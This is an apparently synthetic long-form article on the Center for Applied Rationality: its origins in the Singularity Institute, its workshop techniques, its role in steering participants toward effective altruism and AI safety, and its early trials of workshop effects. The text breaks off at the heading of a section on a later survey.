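# The Center for Applied Rationality's workshops as a route into effective altruism and AI safety

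## How CFAR grew out of the Singularity Institute

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that runs residential workshops on clearer thinking and better decisions. Until it took that name in 2012, it was a project of the Singularity Institute, a small charity concerned with the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, and the two remained connected afterwards. Some people who attended CFAR's workshops later joined effective altruist organisations or began to work on AI risk, and from 2016 CFAR's largest institutional funder supported it mainly for that reason. It has been hard to establish, since the first camp in 2011, whether the workshops caused those careers or attracted people who were already heading towards them.

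Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000. According to the online *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, their stated aim was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. Over the next three years Yudkowsky came to think that a machine far more intelligent than people would not necessarily follow human morality. The core of the concern about AI risk is that people may build something more capable than themselves whose goals conflict with theirs, and then be unable to correct the mistake. Those who share this concern count AI among the existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The Institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

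Yudkowsky also wrote about how to think. From 2006 he and Robin Hanson were the main writers of the blog Overcoming Bias, and in 2009 he started LessWrong, a website where readers discuss how to reason better. His essays there, known as the Sequences, cover probability, cognitive biases and how people fool themselves. A community of "rationalists" formed around the site, with local groups in several cities.

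Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find how to do the most good with money and careers, was growing at the same time. Its early organisations included GiveWell, which recommends charities, and 80,000 Hours, which advises on careers. Existential risk was one of the movement's several concerns. A recent job notice from the Centre for Effective Altruism, *A unique opportunity to be in the room where it happens*, still mentions it alongside poverty and factory farming.

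### Why an AI-risk group wanted to teach reasoning

In a 2016 New York Times Magazine article about CFAR, Jennifer Kahn gave a simple explanation of its origin, which Issa Rice quotes at the top of the online *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. According to Kahn, Yudkowsky had found over the years that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it. In 2011 Anna Salamon, who had worked at the Institute since 2008, volunteered to find a way around this problem.

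The idea of using rationality to find people is much older than 2011. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky told a mailing list in April 2003, six years before LessWrong existed, that the Institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and he mentioned plans for a book on rationality that would attract talent.

Yudkowsky gave a further reason in *Go Forth and Create the Art!* (2009), an essay that closed a long run of posts. He complained that his "art of rationality", a subject he cared about, was only half built. The gaps he felt most keenly were the lack of a good remedy for akrasia (failing to do what one has judged best) and for the trouble people have working together as a group. Nor had anyone worked out how to train people in the art, or how to check that the training worked. He left all this to his readers because he had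 other things to do. AI risk hardly figures in the argument.

It also warned that nobody was likely to develop the remaining methods just by thinking about rationality, since Yudkowsky had developed his own while working on AI. He allowed that he might be wrong, and that the next advance might come from studying rationality directly, with no more important application in mind. CFAR, whose staff did nothing but design and teach rationality exercises, relied on the possibility he thought less likely.

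Salamon stated the motive most directly in April 2011, when she announced the first camp in *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk* (2011). She explained that the Singularity Institute was paying for the camp because it wanted to reduce existential risk and needed "more rational, effective people" to do so. She said some could train to do the research, some could fund it, and others could use their influence toward good outcomes.

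Kahn describes a different problem, a public that reasons badly about AI and dismisses the danger. Salamon's concern is a shortage of capable people on the Institute's own side. The two problems overlap, since people who think the danger absurd will neither study it nor fund its study. But they call for different students, and the 2011 camp was clearly meant for people who already knew something of the Institute's thinking. Salamon told newcomers that the sessions would make sense to them if they had read at least twenty posts from the core Sequences. Anyone who had done so had spent hours reading the Institute's founder, and had probably met his views on AI. Kahn gets the date, the person and the underlying cause right, but leaves out that the first camp aimed to develop sympathisers and move them, as the announcement put it, onto "a path toward reducing existential risk".

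### The camps of 2011

The Institute had planned a Rationality Boot Camp of about ten weeks for that summer, and the premises it rented turned out to come with a free week at the start. Several LessWrong readers had already complained that they could not spare a whole summer, so the organisers used the free week for a short version, the minicamp that became the ancestor of CFAR's later workshops.

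The program ran from May 28 to June 4, 2011, in Berkeley. The Institute paid for tuition, meals and shared rooms in a rented house, and offered some help with flights. Salamon taught with Luke Muehlhauser, who became the Institute's executive director that year, and Divia Melwani. Besides rationality exercises, the plan included five three-hour sessions on "social effectiveness", covering body language, fashion sense and social courage. Salamon conceded that a week was too short to learn rationality or how to prevent existential risks, but she thought it was long enough to make a start.

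The Institute, which was looking for future researchers and donors, received 112 applications for just over 20 places and interviewed candidates before choosing. The campers had read the Sequences and had answered an advertisement with existential risk in its title. Some people from the 2011 camps went on to work on AI safety, but a fair number of them might have done so without the week in Berkeley, and the camp's design gives no way to tell how many. The same problem recurs in everything later written about CFAR's results.

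Readers noticed the gap between the aim and the programme. One, who said they were a donor to the Institute, asked how graduates would work to reduce existential risk, and whether there was a long-term plan or the staff were "just trying some things out". Another could not tell whether the camp was meant to turn ordinary LessWrong readers into high achievers or to direct existing high achievers toward better goals. The second model is far easier for recruitment, because it only has to change what people work on, without improving their reasoning.

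The Boot Camp followed immediately. Rice dates it from mid-June to August, but it must have begun a little earlier, because John Faben, a participant, published a blog post called *The first four days* (2011) on Sunday, June 12, about sessions on the previous Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. Faben meant to write mostly about the classes and his reactions to them, and he worried that he had already edited his memories to fit the story in his head.

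Salamon surveyed the minicampers anonymously as they left and published some of the answers the next year. On a scale from zero to ten, the median answer was 10 for whether they were glad they came and 7.5 for whether their lives would go significantly differently because of the camp. Salamon agreed with a commenter who pointed out that people who have just enjoyed an intense week together are poor judges of such things. It is more telling here that none of the eight survey questions she printed concerned existential risk. They covered reasoning, motivation, emotions, social skills and the other people there. An organisation that had paid for the week to get more people working on existential risk might have been expected to put that first.

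### A new organisation, in stages

The future CFAR was incorporated as the "Feynman Foundation" while the Boot Camp was still running. Rice dates the articles of incorporation to July 18, 2011, and the Internal Revenue Service's approval of the foundation as a tax-exempt charity to July 26. Approval within eight days would be very quick, so July 26 is more likely the date from which the exemption counted. CFAR's side later explained that a few people had filed the papers just in case, because tax-exempt status takes so long to obtain. Nobody drew a salary from the foundation, the eventual founders had not all met, and no one had yet decided to create a training organisation.

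Over the following months, Yudkowsky, Salamon and a few others, some paid by the hour and some volunteers, wrote exercises for the curriculum and tried them out on live audiences. They reasoned that people would have to practise the separate skills of rationality, because reading essays about it is like reading essays about baseball. One early unit dealt with the sunk cost fallacy, the habit of continuing something because of what one has already spent on it. Participants worked through quick examples and then, in pairs, looked for cases in their own past and probable future.

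Rice gives the project's name as the "Rationality Group" or "Rationality Org" until May 2012, when the Institute's progress report announced the name Center for Applied Rationality. The project used at least one other name in between, the Center for Modern Rationality, under which it advertised for teachers, programmers and curriculum designers and invited Bay Area residents to Saturday sessions where it taught draft lessons. On July 10, 2012, the directors of the Feynman Foundation amended its articles to rename it the Center for Applied Rationality.

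In the meantime Salamon had announced three more camps in a post titled *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* (2012). Two were long weekends, in May and June, and the third was eight days in late July. The post reused much of the earlier announcement's wording but dropped "Existential Risk" from the title. The camp was now for "world-optimizers" who wanted to make a better world. Discussion of existential risk had moved to individual meetings for those who were interested, as had conversations with Institute staff about where to give money. The post also dropped the question about why the Institute was paying, since participants now paid a good part of the cost, at $650 for a weekend and $1,500 for the long camp.

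The organisers had reasons to appeal more widely, whether or not their aim had changed. They were charging a fee, and they were embarrassed by how the camps came across. In 2011 one applicant had asked for advice on describing the camp to parents without making it sound like a cult. In 2012 a well-disposed reader told Salamon that her post brought to mind a multilevel marketing seminar or a Christian retreat, and wanted a breakdown of costs to show that the camps were not a fundraiser for the Institute. An organiser answered that lodging and meals came to around $115 a night per person and that Salamon and two colleagues earned $3,000 a month, "so definitely not a Singinst fundraiser".

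The figures support the organiser's claim that the Institute was not making money from the weekend camps. Two dozen participants paying the full fee would have brought in roughly $15,600. Beds and food for four nights cost $460 a head, or some $11,000 in total, and about five people worked full time for over a month beforehand, which added at least $15,000 in wages. A camp that loses money can still be a good way to find future colleagues. Salamon had openly described that possibility a year before, but the organiser's reply did not address it.

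The Institute was still heavily involved in the 2012 camps. It rented the houses and retreat centres, and the $3,000 a month was its standard salary. Three of the six instructors, Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Salamon, were from the Institute. Because so much carried over from 2011, the public description of the camps probably changed more than the private hopes for them, though the posts alone cannot prove it.

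The remaining three instructors were Julia Galef, Andrew Critch and Michael Smith, who later went by Valentine. CFAR's website lists them and Salamon as its four founders, and the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Center for Applied Rationality* quotes that sentence. Yudkowsky is not listed, although he helped write the curriculum and taught at the camps.

Salamon, who had run the project from the start and provided the connection to the Institute, became executive director. Galef, a blogger and podcaster, was the one with experience explaining these ideas to the public, and she served as president until the end of 2016. Critch had done research in applied mathematics and theoretical computer science. Smith had a doctorate in mathematics education and was the only one of the four with academic training in how people learn. The four had somewhat different ideas of what the organisation was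 for, and these differences came into the open in 2016.

A critic on LessWrong thought these credentials were thin for people who proposed to teach others to be rational, successful and altruistic. The critic argued that such teachers should already have been successful scientists or entrepreneurs, or have done something that unquestionably helped many people. A defender replied that nobody could have a track record in a subject that CFAR was still inventing. Both points seem right, which means early participants were taking a lot on trust.

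No single date marks CFAR's separation from the Institute, but the best estimate for the practical break is the second half of 2012. CFAR had its own charter from 2011 and its own name from the spring of 2012, but the Institute was still renting CFAR's premises that July. By November CFAR was selling a workshop in its own name to a new audience. In their announcement of a weekend for entrepreneurs (2012), CFAR's staff contrasted it with their previous camps, which they had aimed at LessWrong readers, and promised ambitious, practically minded company and help in applying the material to a business. CFAR's *Application* for a logistics manager, an undated job advertisement from the same early period, describes a young nonprofit that used cognitive science to teach critical thinking. The description does not mention AI, although it refers readers to Yudkowsky's fiction and to one of his Sequences.

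The Institute also had reasons to separate from CFAR. Under Muehlhauser, it was shifting from public outreach to technical research and no longer wanted to teach rationality as well. The two groups stayed close and still shared an office at the end of 2013.

### The purpose CFAR announced in 2013

CFAR's fundraising post *Why CFAR?* (December 2013) is the fullest early statement of the new organisation's purpose. By then CFAR had five salaried staff and spent about $40,000 a month. Its workshops made a profit, which helped pay for everything else. The staff wrote that their long-term goal was to create people "who can and will solve important problems", whatever those problems turned out to be.

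That phrase contains two purposes. CFAR would develop and teach rationality so that people were able to solve important problems, and at least some of those it taught would have to choose to work on the problems that mattered most. The post divides these purposes into three qualities. Competence is the ability to get things done by working hard, following through on plans and organising other people. Epistemic rationality is the ability to form accurate beliefs, especially where data are scarce, wishful thinking is tempting or the conventional wisdom is wrong. "Do-gooding" is a desire to make the world better for everyone and the habit of looking for projects that might help a lot.

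The phrase about whatever the problems turn out to be made the goal cause-neutral, meaning that it favoured no problem in advance, but it did not exclude AI. That winter, CFAR mentioned AI in its case for a summer programme for mathematically gifted school students, arguing that some key figure in the future development of AI would quite possibly have had outstanding mathematics scores at school. A donor who cared about AI risk and a donor who cared about global poverty could both approve of the goal, though each would have been making an assumption about which problems well-trained people end up working on.

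Most of the discussion under the post was about the link between ability and choice. One reader doubted that CFAR did as much good as organisations devoted explicitly to doing good, such as GiveWell. Another answered with a toy model. Suppose a gift to an effective charity helps *n* people, and the same sum given to CFAR leads two people who give badly to give as well as the donor does. The gift to CFAR then helps 2*n* people. The algebra is sound, but the conclusion depends on the unsupported assumption that the gift would change how two people give. A third participant pointed out that GiveWell was already more than doubling its following every year, so CFAR had to outperform both a direct gift and a fast-growing rival at the same task.

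The same commenter questioned the word "create". The activities in the post looked like a mixture of selecting people who already had the qualities, connecting them with one another, and training them. Creating such people from scratch would be harder, and the post gave no clear evidence that CFAR had done it. CFAR deserves some credit for what its alumni later achieved if the workshops mostly trained people, but much of it would have happened anyway if they mostly selected them. Connecting people falls between the two, since an introduction can change someone's career without changing how they reason.

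CFAR's classes at the time did not give the three qualities equal attention. Ben Hoffman, who had been at the 2011 minicamp and later attended a CFAR workshop, wrote in *CFAR – Second Impression and a Bleg* that the classes had become far better honed and more practical. But he was disappointed that much of the material on forming true beliefs seemed to have been neglected or dropped, even though it was potentially valuable for "saving the world". Others who knew the workshops found little in them about doing good effectively. The staff acknowledged some of this in their plans for 2014, which included more classes on epistemic rationality, a two-day alumni event on epistemic rationality and effective altruism, and closer ties with the effective altruism community.

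One supporter thought the workshops encouraged people to do good in another way. CFAR gave scholarships to people who wanted to improve the world, and the other participants spent several days with them. Much of the conversation at meals and in the evenings was about improving the world, and the supporter knew of participants who had left with ideas they were now working on together.

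## What happened at a workshop and in the mentoring afterwards

If talk at meals sometimes turned people toward larger problems, it matters who was at the table and what they had practised that day. Following an imaginary participant through a mainline workshop, CFAR's standard introductory course, helps show both. She is 25, the median age at the workshops, and halfway through a PhD that she no longer enjoys. CFAR recommends its workshops to doctoral students and to people thinking of leaving their careers, so she fits the intended audience.

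### Applying and paying

Galef (2013) wrote in *New applied rationality workshops (April, May, and July)* that the application form took less than ten minutes. CFAR now also interviews applicants, usually for 10 to 15 minutes, to answer their questions and check that the workshop suits them. It advises some people not to attend, including those with high anxiety or a lot of pressing stress, because much of the work involves wrestling with their own current problems.

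The full price of a workshop in 2013 was $3,900, or $3,400 without the final day of practice. A weekend camp had cost $650 the year before. The fee was still $3,900 a few years later, and at the end of 2017 a LessWrong reader put it at about $4,000. In October 2014 CFAR tried a cheaper workshop that lasted a day and a half. Today it charges between $1,900 and $4,900 depending on income, with the lowest rate for people under 25 or earning less than $75,000 a year. According to CFAR, the fees cover the workshop and about half of its operating expenses.

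Galef called the $3,900 a low-risk investment because CFAR would refund anyone who thought the workshop had not been worth it. But one alumnus had decided before going that he was very unlikely to ask for his money back, and he knew someone who was disappointed but had not asked. A man who was considering a workshop said he would feel guilty taking money from people he had just spent four days with. A low refund rate would therefore be poor evidence of how many people were satisfied.

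Our student might well have paid much less than full price. In *Review and Thoughts on Current Version of CFAR Workshop*, Gleb Tsipursky wrote that CFAR's free and discounted places went mainly to people involved in effective altruism, especially those concerned with existential risk. Tsipursky ran a small nonprofit that promoted rationality and effective altruism, had donated to CFAR for years, and attended on a scholarship.

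In the discussion under his review, a European reader estimated that the trip could cost him $5,500 including travel. Tsipursky suggested a scholarship, since the reader sounded sympathetic to effective altruism and such people usually got some discount. The reader replied that he was not all that committed to effective altruism and thought it more sensible to try a cheap local meetup first.

So CFAR was selecting people before the workshop began. Someone with a good salary and no interest in existential risk had to be willing to pay several thousand dollars, while people who wanted to work on existential risk might attend for free. If alumni later went into AI safety more often than other clever people their age, that would be partly because of whom CFAR had subsidised.

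### In the house

CFAR rented retreat centres, most of them in the San Francisco Bay Area, where participants ate together and generally shared bedrooms. According to The Wall Street Journal's *More Rational Resolutions*, 23 people attended a workshop in Ossining, New York, in November 2013. An older version of CFAR's FAQ, which Rice quotes in the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, gives about 32 participants as typical and 60 as the maximum. Tsipursky's workshop had around 50.

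On its *Applied Rationality Workshops* page, CFAR promises at least one staff member for every five participants, and Tsipursky counted about 20 staff and volunteers, or two for every five participants. Classes in 2013 had only four to six people, and the instructors kept reshuffling the groups so that everyone met. Over four days our student would have had long conversations with many people who had chosen to work for CFAR or to volunteer for a weekend.

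The same page advertises "96 hours of fully immersive instruction", which is the total length of four days, nights included. The workshops Galef announced had 18 hours of classes, six a day for three days, followed by the optional day of practice. The later format runs for four and a half days, with about eight hours of classes on each full day.

On CFAR's *sample schedule* for its current workshops, participants arrive in the evening, attend an opening session and then write a "bugs list" of problems they want to solve, things they would like to start doing, and other goals. In later classes, participants practice on items from the list, so they work on their own lives rather than invented puzzles. Our student writes that she keeps putting off her thesis and is not sure she should finish it.

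Classes start at nine the next morning. The first day covers gut-level predictions, planning habits, goal factoring and reference class forecasting, or predicting how a project will go from how similar projects went. The second includes Focusing, the psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin's method for putting a vague feeling into words, and a class on finding the beliefs that an opinion depends on. On the third day participants discuss the most important problems in their fields and in their lives. On the fourth they mostly work on something of their own choice, and the day ends with short talks and a party.

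The earlier evenings have activities too. In one, volunteers run small experiments on their own inhibitions, such as singing in public or asking a stranger for something, and compare what happens with what they feared. In 2013 the evenings included parties and impromptu lessons on the Rubik's cube, and people who weren't taking part talked. Tsipursky regretted going to bed early on the first couple of nights, because he thought the conversations were as useful as the classes. He wished he had taken supplements to stay awake for them.

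One reader of Galef's announcement asked why CFAR needed a house when the rest of education was moving online, and pointed out that even worthless retreats collect glowing testimonials. Some replies defended teaching in person, and one compared rationality to a martial art, which few people would try to learn from a website. But much of the defence was about the other people at the workshops. An alumnus of the January workshop said that an unplanned five-minute conversation had completely changed his attitude to nutrition and exercise. Another participant described people becoming more emotionally open over the weekend, and added that anyone who paid $3,900 for a workshop was likely to be a valuable contact. If a short conversation can change someone's attitude to diet and exercise, it can presumably also change which careers they consider, even if they haven't learned any technique.

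### Goal factoring

CFAR's staff had modest expectations of any single technique. In *Center for Applied Rationality Workshop (2018)*, Duncan Sabien, then CFAR's curriculum director, told an effective altruism conference that the techniques were "all sort of fake". He compared them to the kicks and punches of a martial art, which beginners drill so that they can later fight without thinking about them. He said that most staff and alumni rarely sat down to do goal factoring, and that people who collected techniques like items on a checklist tended to stop improving early. Participants still spent most of their class time on the techniques, and goal factoring applies directly to a career.

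The method starts from the idea that people usually do things for several reasons at once, and could often achieve the same goals more efficiently another way. Sabien's example was someone who goes to law or medical school to please their parents. He asked whether this was the most efficient way to make them happy.

The handbook chapter *Goal Factoring* describes five steps. In the first, our student chooses an action, "continue the PhD". In the second, she prepares to accept any answer, including that she should carry on as she is. If she has secretly decided to leave, she will only use the remaining steps to look for excuses. In the third, she writes down everything the action gets her, including her social standing and her sense of who she is, and distinguishes wanting to be a scientist from wanting to look like one.

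She then checks the list with a "button test". She imagines a button that would give her everything on the list without the PhD, and asks whether she would press it. If she hesitates, something is probably missing. She does hesitate, and finds that she would hate to think of herself as someone who gives up, so she adds this to the list. Galef (2013), in *Three ways CFAR has changed my view of rationality*, gave a similar case. Someone who practises martial arts for exercise and self-defence might reason that jogging to work and carrying Mace would take less time. If the thought of switching still makes them sad, they have another reason they had not noticed, perhaps that martial arts are cool.

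In the fourth step, our student looks for another way to get each item, one at a time, before trying to combine the answers into a plan.

| What the PhD provides | Another way to get it |
|---|---|
| An income for three years | A salaried research job |
| Training from a better researcher | The same job, with a good senior colleague, or a new supervisor |
| Colleagues interested in the same questions | A reading group, or a laboratory elsewhere |
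| Her parents' pride | Telling them properly about the work she would do instead |
| Not being someone who gives up | Finishing the paper that is nearly done before she goes |
| A doctorate, which academic posts require | Nothing, though a leave of absence would keep the option open |

The last row shows the limits of the method, since some benefits cannot be had separately. But the list suggests a plan she had not considered while choosing between staying and leaving. She could finish the paper, take six months' leave and try a research job. In the fifth step, a reality check, she imagines in detail carrying out the plan and notices whether it leaves out anything important or whether she would avoid doing it.

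CFAR's own worked example was less drastic. Valentine Smith, one of the founders, was teaching while he developed the early rationality seminars, and he resented the hours he spent marking. He identified six purposes of marking, including giving students feedback and showing that he cared. After listing some absurd alternatives, such as assigning grades at random, he had the students correct their own work during the test. They wrote in black pen, and every ten minutes or so he projected the solution and they switched to red. After a few attempts, this method served all six purposes and saved most of the time he had spent marking.

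According to the chapter, the technique comes from no particular body of psychological research. CFAR labels it "anecdotally strong", its term for classes with little or no formal research behind them that staff have refined with participants' feedback. The suggested reading includes Daniel Kahneman on "narrow framing", people's habit of considering each decision in isolation, and a study in which Sheldon and Kasser found that people whose daily goals fit their larger ones tend to report greater well-being. These give some reason to expect goal factoring to help, but neither tests it.

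For recruitment, the second column of the table matters most. The procedure does not favour any career, but a participant can only write down alternatives she has heard of. A student working alone may think of a job at a technology company, while one staying in a house with people from MIRI and the effective altruist organisations may well hear about other kinds of research job over dinner.

### Trigger-action plans

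Our student now has a plan, but she may forget it within days. Sabien thought this happens because people live largely on autopilot. They make a resolution in January and have made no progress by March because they never thought of it again.

A trigger-action plan, or TAP, links a specific cue to a specific response. She first decides on her goal, which is to finish the paper. Next she picks a trigger she cannot fail to notice. "In the morning" is too vague, but "when I put my coffee down on the desk" will do. Then she chooses an action small enough to do at once, such as opening the file before she looks at her email. Finally she imagines the sequence several times, so that the cue will bring the action to mind without effort. If the plan fails, she changes the trigger or makes the action smaller.

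Of the four techniques, this one has the clearest origin in scientific research. CFAR says it came out of work on implementation intentions, the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer's term for plans of the form "if X happens, I will do Y", and is broadly similar to them. Tsipursky intended to start with TAPs when he got home, using what CFAR called "overlearning", which meant applying one technique to everything he did until it became automatic.

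### Murphyjitsu

The name "Murphyjitsu" combines Murphy's law, that anything that can go wrong will, with jujitsu. A participant makes a plan, imagines that the deadline has passed and the plan has failed, and notices how surprised she is. If she isn't shocked, she asks what most likely caused the failure, changes the plan to prevent it, and imagines failing again. The plan is ready when failure would shock her.

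Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, attended the March 2013 workshop and later gave a detailed example under Galef's announcement. He had been sleeping well only one or two nights a week. In his first follow-up session, Salamon helped him look for the ways his bedtime routine failed. One was that he stayed out late and became too tired to walk home to his good mattress. He set a limit of half past midnight and asked people to send him home if they saw him out later. He kept a jacket at the office in case the walk was cold. He also convinced himself with a rough calculation that a taxi was worth the money, and mentally rehearsed calling one. He reported that he now slept well almost every night.

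His improvement may have been real, but he wrote within weeks of the workshop, knew all the instructors personally and had taught for CFAR himself.

CFAR traced the technique to the "prehindsight" that many business leaders recommend. The handbook chapter *Murphyjitsu* also links it to academic work on prospective hindsight (treating an imagined outcome as a fact and explaining it), mental contrasting (picturing a goal alongside the obstacles to it) and the planning fallacy (people's tendency to expect their own projects to go faster and better than they do). The chapter is labeled "firm", which *Participant Handbook* (Sabien, 2021) uses for classes that research directly supports. But according to the same chapter, there is no formal research on the whole technique, only support for some of its steps and strong anecdotes, so the label fits those steps rather than the technique as a whole.

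### Double crux

Unlike the other three techniques, which are for one person, double crux is for two people who disagree. CFAR says it invented the method. According to Sabien, the staff asked why some arguments go a hundred times better than others and tried to turn the difference into a procedure. The method seems to be based on their observation of conversations, not on any experiment.

A crux is a reason for a belief that the person would give up if the reason turned out to be false. People who ask themselves why they believe something tend to collect arguments in its favour, so CFAR's instructors told participants to look for cruxes by asking what would make them stop believing it.

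Suppose that on the third evening another participant tells our student she should work on AI risk, and she disagrees. They first narrow the disagreement to whether she should spend her six months' leave on it. Each then looks for a crux. She finds that she is saying no mainly because she thinks nobody can yet do useful research on the subject. If she learned that people were doing it, she would say yes. He recommends it only because he thinks such research is possible, and would stop if he learned that it wasn't. They have found a double crux, a question that both their views depend on. They can now drop the rest of the argument and look at what researchers have produced so far. If they disagree about that too, they repeat the process with that question.

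This will not settle every dispute. Many opinions rest on several weak reasons, and refuting any one of them would not change the person's mind. Sometimes two people want different things. The procedure also treats both people alike, but one side might outnumber the other at the workshop. A sceptic who meets several advocates of work on AI risk over a long weekend has several chances to be persuaded, while each advocate faces only one sceptic.

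### AI risk in class and over dinner

AI risk was almost absent from the official programme of the mainline workshop. The 2021 handbook, which grew out of worksheets CFAR had been giving to participants, lists 13 core classes and 13 shorter ones. None has AI, existential risk or effective altruism in its title, and the current timetable has no class on them either. But CFAR warns that the handbook might not reflect what happens outside class.

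Some classes did invite discussion of AI. Sabien opens the handbook with a story about Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories who was notorious for asking colleagues what the most important problems in their fields were, and then why they were not working on them. CFAR taught the "Hamming question" as a core class. The current timetable follows the class with an optional evening session in which participants and staff help one another answer the question. Nobody has to mention AI, but an ambitious student who has just admitted to strangers that her research does not matter much will probably want suggestions for what to work on instead.

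Tsipursky's review has the clearest example of what could happen next. He spent much of his free time promoting effective altruism to the others. He was happiest about a conversation in which he encouraged someone who worked on nuclear disarmament to switch to AI safety research, though he does not report whether that person switched. Tsipursky was a subsidised guest, and the conversation took place without any recruiting by staff. CFAR contributed by choosing the guests and giving them time to talk. This seems to have been partly deliberate. CFAR's staff write in *More details on CFAR’s new workshops*, a later account of the revised workshops, that the classes "still aim partly to prime people to have great conversations during meals/evenings".

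People already working in AI safety also attended. Muehlhauser was so pleased with the March 2013 workshop that he expected to send nearly all of MIRI's staff to one. These attendees would have given newcomers someone to talk to about AI. They also make it harder to count the people who entered the field later, because a list of CFAR alumni working on AI risk will include people who did so before attending.

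### Jennifer Kahn's account

Jennifer Kahn attended a workshop for her New York Times Magazine article of January 2016 and found that some of the techniques helped her change her habits. She learned urge propagation, a way of attaching a distant goal to a feeling strong enough to make a person act now. CFAR later developed it into another technique. The Gulf Times column *can you make your own happiness*, which discussed her article, illustrated the common problem that urge propagation addresses with people who avoid looking at their bank balance because they dread the number, although they would be better off knowing it.

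Kahn was less comfortable with the people than with the methods. She criticised the groupthink, jargon and lack of privacy, and the columnist thought she made the workshop sound "a bit cultish".

LessWrong readers took this calmly. The post *“The Happiness Code”—New York Times on CFAR* called the article mostly quite positive, apart from some eye-rolling about Yudkowsky and MIRI and about people who take cryonics and polyamory seriously. One reader found the description fair. Another complained that the quotations from Yudkowsky dated from 2001 or earlier, about a decade before CFAR existed. CFAR does not seem to have replied publicly.

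CFAR could hardly have disputed the lack of privacy, since it tells applicants to expect shared bedrooms and more than 12 hours a day of classes and conversation, and suggests that anyone who finds this torturous should not come. The more recent *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* adds that people can always step away for a break. The jargon is harder to judge. A short name helps people remember a procedure, and Sabien told his audience that naming things was very important. But a private vocabulary also marks who belongs, and someone who has spent four days learning to speak like the group will find it easier to talk to its members afterwards than to her old colleagues.

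If the workshops were a route into AI safety, groupthink is the most serious charge against them. CFAR taught double crux so that people would change their minds for good reasons. But our student would have heard the arguments about AI while she was tired, excited and fond of the people making them. Afterwards, she might not be able to tell how much of her new opinion came from the arguments.

### Calls, reunions and teaching

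The course continued after the party on the last night. CFAR's staff knew that many participants went home with plenty of plans and then practised nothing. Muehlhauser advised participants to expect 50 exciting new things to do but to attempt only a few, with help from whoever was making the follow-up calls.

In 2013 the workshop fee included six weeks of one-to-one follow-ups with staff. When Tsipursky attended, participants could join six group video calls and have four individual sessions with staff or trained volunteers. CFAR also paired participants for further conversations, though his pairing did not work out. On the day of one group call, he was not sure how many others would join. CFAR now offers four coaching calls with a staff member.

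These calls would come at a useful time for our student. During the workshop she could only imagine asking for six months' leave, but three weeks later she might have spoken to her supervisor and be losing her nerve. A mentor who helps her through that could influence her career more than any class. It is also much harder to get that help from a book than to learn the techniques from one, which supports CFAR's claim to some of the credit if she makes the change.

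Attending also made her a permanent member of a network. Galef promised alumni a place at future parties and events and on the online forums, and introductions to people from other workshops they might get on or work with. By the spring of 2013 the network had several hundred members. Alumni held a reunion every year, and from 2016 they met at Westminster Woods, a camp north of San Francisco. According to Rice's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, the 2019 reunion stopped when four people in Guy Fawkes masks arrived to protest against CFAR and the police closed the road, but it resumed the next day.

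Alumni who wanted more could help run workshops. *CFAR 2017 Retrospective* (2017) describes an experimental instructor training programme in which twelve alumni practised during five workshops between February and May. In June the new instructors ran a workshop in Seattle by themselves, from finding participants to designing the classes. Salamon and another senior member of staff attended as ordinary participants for the first time. CFAR repeated the training in 2019, when 20 candidates reached the second phase, according to the newsletters in its *Developing clear thinking for the sake of humanity’s future*.

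CFAR also ran advanced courses for alumni. It held "Tier II" workshops in July and December 2017 to continue from where the introductory workshop ended, though staff admitted that they were not yet as coherent as the introductory one. In January 2019 Eli Tyre led an experimental workshop on double crux for about a dozen invited alumni.

Effective altruism and AI are more visible in these later activities than in the introductory timetable. In August 2017 CFAR ran a three-day workshop for 14 people just before Effective Altruism Global, the movement's main conference, and several said they enjoyed the conference more because they already knew one another. That October the effective altruism group in Prague found the venue and handled the logistics for two standard workshops there. The December Tier II course drew on a meeting with MIRI's researchers. Sabien had noticed that MIRI's question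 of how far people should constrain a machine that knows more than they do resembled CFAR's question of when people should keep a promise to themselves after learning something new.

An alumna who stayed involved would therefore repeatedly meet these ideas and the people who held them. If our student took up AI research two years after her workshop, it would be hard to tell which part of this had influenced her, or whether she kept coming back because she was already interested.

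The pandemic stopped the large gatherings in 2020. By that September CFAR was testing a coaching programme, which kept the workshops' individual conversations without bringing participants together in a house. CFAR offered help with things people cared about, while its staff learned how people make progress on them.

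## Whether the workshops changed the people who took them

CFAR's staff studied how participants had changed a year after a workshop, first with a small randomised trial in 2012 and then with a larger survey of people who attended in 2014 and 2015. The results are moderately encouraging about participants' motivation and habits but include very little about their reasoning.

### The trial of 2012

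CFAR ran a randomised trial with 32 applicants to its summer workshops, admitting 15 at random and using the other 17 as controls. Because chance decided who got in, the two groups should have been alike in everything else, including how keen they were to attend. Both groups answered a survey beforehand and another about a year later, and CFAR also asked their friends to fill out a survey about them.

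At the end of 2013, CFAR reported that participants' income, happiness and exercise had not visibly risen a year after the workshop. The staff added that a trial that small could have detected only a very large effect on something like income. *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys 2015) reported significant increases in emotional stability and in general self-efficacy, the tendency to see problems as solvable and oneself as able to solve them. Keys, CFAR's research associate, warned that a small trial with many questions is prone to false positives and tends to exaggerate the effects it does find.

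One reader of CFAR's 2013 fundraising post was delighted that CFAR had run a trial, but disappointed that it seemed to ignore the negative results, and asked whether any evidence would persuade it to shut down. CFAR replied that the staff had expected mostly negative results, and had asked a lot of questions to find out which were worth testing properly. That is a reasonable defence of a pilot study, provided a proper trial follows. CFAR said it would run one soon if it had the money, but its next study had no control group.

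CFAR was also slow to publish the details. In December 2015 a member of the control group complained on LessWrong that the results had never appeared, and said this made the newer study harder to trust. Keys agreed that CFAR should have posted the numbers, and said the staff hadn't done so because they thought the trial was too small to be informative.

The trial included one attempt to grade reasoning directly. Before the workshop, participants gave interviews about intellectual topics, which CFAR coded for epistemic rationality. The coding was unreliable and took a lot of work, so CFAR did not repeat the interviews afterwards, and the measure produced no result. It was probably the most relevant measure in the trial, because CFAR hoped to help people form accurate beliefs.

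### The survey of 2014 and 2015

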